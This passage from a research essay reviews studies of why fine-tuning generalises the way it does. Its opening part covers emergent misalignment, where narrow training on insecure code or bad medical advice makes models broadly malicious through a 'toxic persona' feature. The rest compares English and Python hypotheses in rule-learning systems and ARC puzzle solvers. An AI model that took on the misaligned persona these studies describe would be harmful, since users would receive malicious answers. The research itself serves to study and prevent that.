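Using a feature that is four times as strong therefore carries a quarter of the penalty. This resembles complexity conditional on the pretrained network. Under other starting conditions, the penalty does not depend on pretraining.

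Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a "toxic persona" feature of this sort in GPT-4o. It was active in every misaligned version they examined. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. They conclude that an intuitive description of the training task, such as "producing insecure code", leaves out part of what training changes inside the model.

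It would be natural to describe this persona as the rule "be evil", but Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, give reasons for doubt. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each test question was from the training data in the model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, closer questions got more malicious answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. (They averaged groups of up to 20 questions first, which removes noise and so probably makes the relation look stronger.)

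They then prompted four of the original models to be evil. On a common set of questions, the average correlation was −0.08, compared with −0.75 for the fine-tuned versions. The models varied a lot, and one showed a clear negative correlation when prompted. Still, if fine-tuning had simply taught the models to be evil, the two averages should have been much closer.

Li and colleagues also changed the format of the training data but not its content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into computer functions that return it. These changes cut broad misalignment by about half on average. Even the length of the answers can matter, though nobody would mention it when stating either rule. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost immediately, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length.

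*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence for the role of features. Mehri and Schütze assigned each continent an arbitrary animal, so Paris was paired with "crab" because it is in Europe. They fine-tuned models on some of these pairs without mentioning continents, then asked for the animals of other places, such as Munich. They did the same with 70 relations, including a company's headquarters and a town's population band, in eleven models.

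All the hidden rules have much the same form in English, "things that share a property share an animal", but models learned some far better than others. The best predictor of how well they learned a rule was how easily a simple linear classifier could identify the property from the network's activity before fine-tuning. Across relations, this had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with accuracy on new places, compared with 0.63 to 0.74 for the model's ability to state the property, for example by completing "Paris is located in" with "Europe". Something else about the relations could still explain part of these correlations.

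Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, changed the features directly. They trained small transformers on two tasks, copying the first symbol of a string and copying the last. Some networks saw equal amounts of both tasks throughout training, while others saw nine times as much of one at the start and equal amounts by the end. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks to refuse one task.

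The networks with equal amounts throughout often refused the other task too, especially early in fine-tuning, because they used the same part of the network for both tasks. The other networks seldom refused it. Disabling that part in the first group cut accuracy to about half on each task. In the second group, disabling it cut accuracy on copying the first symbol to 2% but left accuracy on copying the last at 99%. "Refuse to copy the last symbol" is the same sentence for every network, so its length can't explain the difference. But the networks were tiny, and only 22 of the 100 with equal amounts learned both tasks well enough to include in the comparison.

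### How to separate them

If fine-tuning favoured the rule that is easiest to state, a careful reader of the training data should often be able to guess what the model will learn. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, showed machine-learning researchers examples from 64 datasets and asked which behaviour each dataset would cause. The researchers were right 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A leading language model was right 86% of the time. But most of these datasets came from a search for surprising effects, so people might do much better on ordinary data.

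It is difficult to vary the length of a rule directly. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* describes an attempt in which small models learned from a mixture of correct multiplication and a false rule. The false rule added a number from a fixed table to the first product in a problem and left the rest of the working correct. A longer table made the rule longer without changing the type of calculation. The models' preference for the correct answer grew with the table, as it would if they preferred shorter rules, but this isn't evidence of such a preference. A model that hasn't learned the table spreads its probability over all the entries, so any single false answer gets a low probability.

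A better test would vary a rule's length in words separately from the number of features it needs. Researchers could train one copy of a model only on texts that define "zorping" as giving bad medical advice and behaving normally otherwise. They could train a second copy to sort medical questions from other questions, without teaching it the new word. A reader of Turner and colleagues' post suggested this second kind of training to make narrow fine-tuning easier. The researchers would then fine-tune both copies, and an unchanged one, on the same bad medical advice.

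If verbal length matters, the first copy should become less broadly misaligned than the unchanged one, because it has a one-word name for the narrow rule. If it matters how simply the model's features can represent the rule, the second copy should improve more. Learning a word may also create a feature, as the Bob experiment suggests, so the researchers would need to check the first copy's internal activity before fine-tuning it. The clearest evidence that verbal length matters would be less broad misalignment in a copy that had learned the word without gaining a stronger feature for the rule.

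## Does it help to write hypotheses in English, in code or in both?

Some systems use a language model to write hypotheses in English, Python or both. Researchers can change the language of the hypotheses and compare the results, which is much harder when a rule exists only in a network's weights. They have built these systems both to imitate how people learn concepts and to solve puzzles.

### The Number Game

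In the Number Game, a task from cognitive psychology, a player sees a few numbers that belong to a hidden concept and rates how likely other numbers are to belong to it. After seeing only 16, people think there is about an even chance that 64 belongs. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they are almost certain that the other powers of two belong, though they still think other even numbers, such as 24, might too.

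Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, built a model of how people do this. It works as follows.

1. Codex, a language model trained on source code, reads the example numbers and proposes up to about 100 concepts in English, such as "powers of two".
2. A prior gives each concept a weight.
3. Codex translates each concept into Python, and the program lists the numbers from 1 to 100 that belong to it.
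4. The likelihood treats each example as a random pick from that list, with a small allowance for errors.
5. The model multiplies prior by likelihood. It rates a new number by the share of the total weight that goes to concepts containing that number.

The likelihood is higher for narrower concepts that fit the examples. Up to 100, there are seven powers of two, counting 1, and 50 even numbers. Ignoring the allowance for errors, one example of 16 is therefore about seven times as probable under "powers of two" as under "even numbers". Four examples that fit both concepts are about 2,600 times as probable under "powers of two", which is why a few more numbers make people so much more certain.

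Ellis tried two priors. The untuned prior is the probability that a small language model called CodeGen gives to the English phrase, so it penalises a concept by its text code length. The tuned prior converts the phrase into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and learns from people's ratings how much weight to give each number. With 50 to 100 proposals, the untuned prior predicted eight people's average ratings fairly well and the tuned prior predicted them very closely.

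The predictions became significantly worse when Codex wrote its hypotheses in Python instead of English, even with a tuned prior. One possible reason is that a concept that is short in one language can be long in the other. Suppose the examples are 17, 59 and 73. Most people would probably notice that they are all prime, but they also all leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 14. In English, "prime numbers" takes two words, and "numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 14" takes eleven. In Python, the remainder rule, `n % 14 == 3`, has 11 characters, while a simple test for primes, `n > 1 and all(n % d for d in range(2, n))`, has 41.

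However, Ellis's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. Asking Codex for Python also changes which concepts it proposes, and the tuned prior has no explicit length term. The result supports using English to model people's guesses about numbers, but it doesn't show that people prefer concepts with fewer words.

### A hundred proposals or a billion search moves

Ellis also modelled an experiment in which 1,596 people learned invented words such as "wudsy". In each round, a person saw up to five shapes of different sizes and colours, guessed which ones were wudsy, and then saw the right answers. Some of the 112 hidden concepts depended only on the shape itself, while others, such as "the largest blue one", depended on what else was in the group.

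GPT-4 proposed 100 rules after each round. With a tuned prior, the model explained 81% of the variance in people's answers (R² = 0.81), somewhat more than a program that searched through logical formulas, although the dataset's creator had picked that program's 28 basic operations specially for it.

The rival method made about a million search moves in a single round, compared with 100 proposals from GPT-4, a ratio of 10,000 to one. Its total of about a billion moves covers every round of more than 200 learning curves, so comparing that total with 100 proposals gives a misleading ratio of ten million to one. A GPT-4 proposal also takes far more computation than one search move. The experiment therefore shows that a well-trained model needs few guesses, but it doesn't show that using English makes the whole search take little computation.

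English had a clearer advantage in vocabulary. Ellis added two concepts, shapes with the most common colour and shapes with the least common colour, and 16 new participants learned them. The model correctly predicted that people would learn the first after two rounds. It predicted four rounds for the second, and people took three. The rival couldn't represent either concept because its 28 operations had no way to compare the number of shapes of each colour. Logic can express both concepts if someone adds the right operations, so the problem was this vocabulary, not formal language in general.

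Tuning mattered much more here than in the Number Game. Ellis reports that the untuned prior was "highly sensitive to syntax". A language model can give "green triangles" and "anything that is both triangular and green" very different probabilities, as it can with "computer" and "PC". Logical concepts can be worded in many more ways than "even numbers" can, so wording can affect their probabilities more than meaning does. Text code length alone was therefore a poor approximation of people's priors about complicated rules.

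### English for the prior, Python for the likelihood

*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) represents each hypothesis as an English description and a Python program. The prior depends on the length of the description, and the likelihood depends on whether the program's output matches the data. The system keeps a small pool of hypotheses. When a new example arrives, GPT-4 revises some of them, and the system reweights the pool, drops weak hypotheses and copies strong ones.

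They tested the system on four tasks.

- In the list task, people learned 250 rules for turning one list of numbers into another. With five proposals for each new example, the system predicted people's accuracy far better than a specialised program that searched up to 500,000.
- In a version of the Number Game, the order of the examples mattered. People who saw 30, 31 and 33 first kept favouring "numbers around 30" even after seeing 24, 21, 36 and 39. When 31 came near the end, they chose multiples of three and ignored it. The system did the same.
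- In the game Zendo, players build arrangements of coloured shapes to find a hidden rule. The system predicted their answers better than a program designed for that experiment. Giving it more computation eventually made its predictions worse, which suggests that people consider only a few hypotheses.
- In a shopping task, the system asked questions to find out which product a customer wanted. It used no code here, because Python can't easily test whether a shampoo fits a customer's answer. A language model judged the fit instead.

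Piriyakulkij and colleagues conclude that priors should apply to language-like representations and that programs are better suited to likelihoods. But they used a different prior in three of the tasks, and the differences are large. The table is based on the assumption that the list prior also counts words.

| Task | Weight proportional to | Advantage of 10 words over 20 | In bits |
|---|---|---|---|
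| Number concepts | e^(−words) | About 22,000 times | 14.4 |
| Zendo | 1/words² | 4 times | 2 |
| Lists | 1/length | 2 times | 1 |

These differences can change which hypothesis wins. In the example of 17, 59 and 73, seven numbers up to 100 satisfy the remainder rule and 25 are prime, so Ellis's likelihood favours the remainder rule by a factor of about 46. But its description is nine words longer than "prime numbers". The exponential prior penalises the extra words by a factor of about 8,100, so "prime numbers" wins by roughly 180 to one. The inverse-square prior penalises them by a factor of only 30, so the remainder rule wins by about 1.5 to one.

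Piriyakulkij and colleagues don't report testing these priors against each other or against a prior based on program length. Their evidence for a verbal prior is that the whole system predicts people well, and much of that success may come from GPT-4's proposals. When GPT-4 proposes only five hypotheses at a time, the prior can only weight those few.

Both papers also impose their priors from outside the language model to model people, so neither shows that a language model has a verbal prior of its own. Ellis even instructed GPT-4 to make its rules for the shapes "as simple and general as you can". When GPT-4 answered the questions directly, without the added prior and likelihood, its judgments matched people's much less closely.

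### When verbal length and program length agree

If a programming language has words for the same concepts as English, the two measures of length may agree more often. Kumar, Correa and colleagues found evidence of this in *Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases* (2022), which used four-by-four boards of red and white tiles. To collect boards that people find natural, they hid one tile at a time and asked people what colour it should be if "a very simple rule" had produced the board. Other people then described the 500 most probable boards in words.

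The DreamCoder system wrote programs to draw the same boards. It started with basic commands to move a pen forward, turn it, and lift or lower it. In one version of the experiment, it could also define new commands. DreamCoder adds a command if that reduces the combined length of its command library and the programs that use it. Suppose drawing a U takes 12 commands and 20 boards contain one. Writing out every U takes 240 commands, while defining "U" once and using it 20 times takes 32. Similarly, a concept is worth adding to a reasoner's background knowledge if it saves more bits than its definition takes up.

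When DreamCoder could define new commands, boards with shorter English descriptions also tended to have shorter programs. With only the basic commands, the two lengths were not significantly correlated. One of the learned commands drew the figure that people called a "U shape". How closely verbal length matched program length therefore depended partly on which commands the programming language included.

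Kumar and colleagues then tested whether the same vocabulary could give a network human-like biases. They trained a small network to uncover the red tiles on a board while uncovering as few white ones as possible. People do better on boards that people chose than on control boards, which a neural network generated with similar statistics. The trained network did better on the control boards. But when it was also trained to predict features of people's descriptions, it did better on the boards that people chose, as people do.

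DreamCoder's programs with learned commands had the same effect. Descriptions that just listed the row and column of every red tile did not, and programs with only the basic commands had no clear effect. The effect was therefore not specific to English, since code with a good vocabulary also produced it.

Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because DreamCoder learned its commands from boards that people had selected for simplicity. A library learned from random boards would probably have no command for a U. The network also got its bias from data people had produced, so we can't tell from this experiment what bias a language model gets from ordinary text.

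### One model, with and without code

A system that solves puzzles only needs to find a rule that gives the right answer, even if people would guess a different rule. *Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) compared English and code using the same model, GPT-4, on 100 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection published by the AI researcher François Chollet in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

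| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 gives the answer directly | 17 |
| English rule, then GPT-4 gives the answer | 19 |
| Python programs | 23 |
| English rules, then Python programs | 30 |
| English rules written by people, then Python programs | 45 |

Writing hypotheses in English without code hardly helped. Even with rules written by people, GPT-4 solved 19 puzzles when it applied the rules itself, compared with 45 when it turned them into Python. It could often write a correct program for a rule that it couldn't reliably apply itself.

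The advantage of English with Python over Python alone is less certain. In the combined method, GPT-4 could revise its programs up to three times after seeing their mistakes, but Wang and colleagues describe no such revisions for Python alone. Before any revisions, the combined method solved 24 puzzles, only one more than Python alone. A set of list puzzles provides better evidence that English helps. Each method produced 64 programs, and starting with English raised accuracy from 59% to 69%. On a set of text-editing tasks, starting with English made no difference.

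Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, applied the same method to 100 list rules. It learned roughly as many rules as people did, and more than GPT-4o and Codex learned when they wrote Python directly. But it could use up to 257 model calls per task, while the direct method generated only one program, so some of its advantage may come from more attempts.

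### Evolving rules in Python and in English

Jeremy Berman, a software entrepreneur, has built two ARC solvers of similar design, one that writes its hypotheses in English and one that writes them in Python. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes the Python version. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 writes many functions, the system runs them on the example grids, and the best ones become starting points for the next generation. With up to 500 functions per puzzle, the system scored 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1, the original benchmark. The model alone scored 14%, according to *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark's competitions.

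About ten months later, Berman replaced the Python functions with English instructions, as he describes in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*. He had found that many rules in ARC-AGI-2, a harder version released in 2025, would need long, brittle code. Grok-4, a model from xAI, wrote up to 40 sets of instructions for each puzzle, and other copies of Grok-4 tested each set by following it on the example grids. This version scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, where the previous record was 25%.

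The rise from 53.6% to 79.6% can't be attributed to English alone, because Berman also switched to a newer model trained to reason at length. He reports no result for Grok-4 with evolved Python. The closest comparison may be Pang's system, described in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), which combined this kind of evolution with DreamCoder's idea of a growing library. It scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1 and 26.0% on ARC-AGI-2, only slightly below Berman's English version. The systems may differ in other ways, but these scores make it unlikely that English has a large advantage over code with a good vocabulary.

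In February 2026 the AI company Imbue got a much higher score with code. According to Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026), evolving Python programs with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 95.1% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with 88.1% for the model alone. With the weaker Gemini 3 Flash, the score rose from 34.0% to 61.4%. (Official rankings use a separate set of puzzles, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with Berman's.)

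Imbue prompts the model to describe the rule in English before writing the Python. The company also tried evolving rules in English only, but this cost much more and brought no significant improvement. The extra cost makes sense, since a computer can run a Python function almost for free, while applying an English rule takes another call to a language model.

Imbue also gives a small reward for simple programs. Fit to the examples makes up 90% of a program's score, a model's judgment of how well the program will work on the new grids makes up 7%, and the last 3% depends on the program's length and on how many fixed numbers and colours it contains. Among programs that fit all the examples, Imbue found that the simpler ones were slightly more likely to be right. For instance, every example in one puzzle has a red dividing line, but the new grids have a yellow or a green one. A program that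 looks for red fits the examples but fails on the new grids. An English rule can avoid this by referring to a "line" without giving its colour, and the penalty on fixed colours favours programs that do the same.

A solver can also use several formats side by side. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Land (2026) had models attempt each puzzle separately with text, images and code. A judge model then read all the reasoning and chose among the answers. This system scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2, when the best single model scored 54.2%. The formats tended to produce different wrong answers, so using all of them made it more likely that at least one attempt was right.

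All these scores are now mainly of historical interest. By the end of February 2026, a system from Confluence Lab had solved 97.9% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, according to Imbue, leaving too few unsolved to show much difference between English and code. Even before that, the choice of language seems to have explained little of the variation in scores. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 82 approaches and found that scores fell by a factor of two to three between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether a system searched for programs, used only neural networks or combined the two.

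### What a program can check

An English hypothesis can be so vague that no example contradicts it. In one puzzle that Wang and colleagues used, GPT-4 summarised its ideas as an instruction to expand or duplicate the coloured shapes "according to the specified pattern", without saying what the pattern was. A reader who already knows the answer might accept this. A program has to give every cell a colour, so it can't leave the pattern unspecified, and a single wrong cell reveals a mistake.

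But GPT-4 turned that vague instruction into a correct program. The prompt for writing the program also included the example grids, so GPT-4 could work out the pattern from them. In Parab and colleagues' list tasks, the system still solved the test example 37% of the time when neither the original English hypotheses nor the summaries contained a correct rule. The success of those programs is no evidence that the English descriptions they came from were correct.

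The translator must not see the data if we want to test the description itself. Ellis translated each concept from its wording alone. Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) did the same in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, and they point out that the rule then has to contain all the information needed to apply it. They also had GPT-4 apply its own rules in place of an exact interpreter. On one task, translating invented commands into sequences of symbols, the share of problems solved fell from over 80% to almost zero. GPT-4 is an old model, but the experiment shows why we should test a model's ability to state a rule separately from its ability to follow it.

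A failed program doesn't always refute the hypothesis either, because the translator may have misread it. For another ARC puzzle, a person wrote that the left side of the grid had a "color pattern". GPT-4 took this to mean the first three columns and wrote a program that failed. In its own description, GPT-4 called the same thing a "3x3 colored square", and the program written from that description worked. The person's rule was correct, and another person would probably have understood it.

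Hiding the data from the translator matters most for hypotheses like Heinlein's. Suppose a translator has to turn "A witch did it" into a program that prints the 1,000 alternating digits from the first section. If it sees only the sentence, which doesn't specify those digits, its program will almost certainly fail. If it can also see the digits, it can write `print('01'*500)`. A system that scores the description for brevity and the program for fit would then rank "A witch did it" above "The digits 0 and 1 alternate", because both have programs that fit perfectly and the first sentence is two words shorter.
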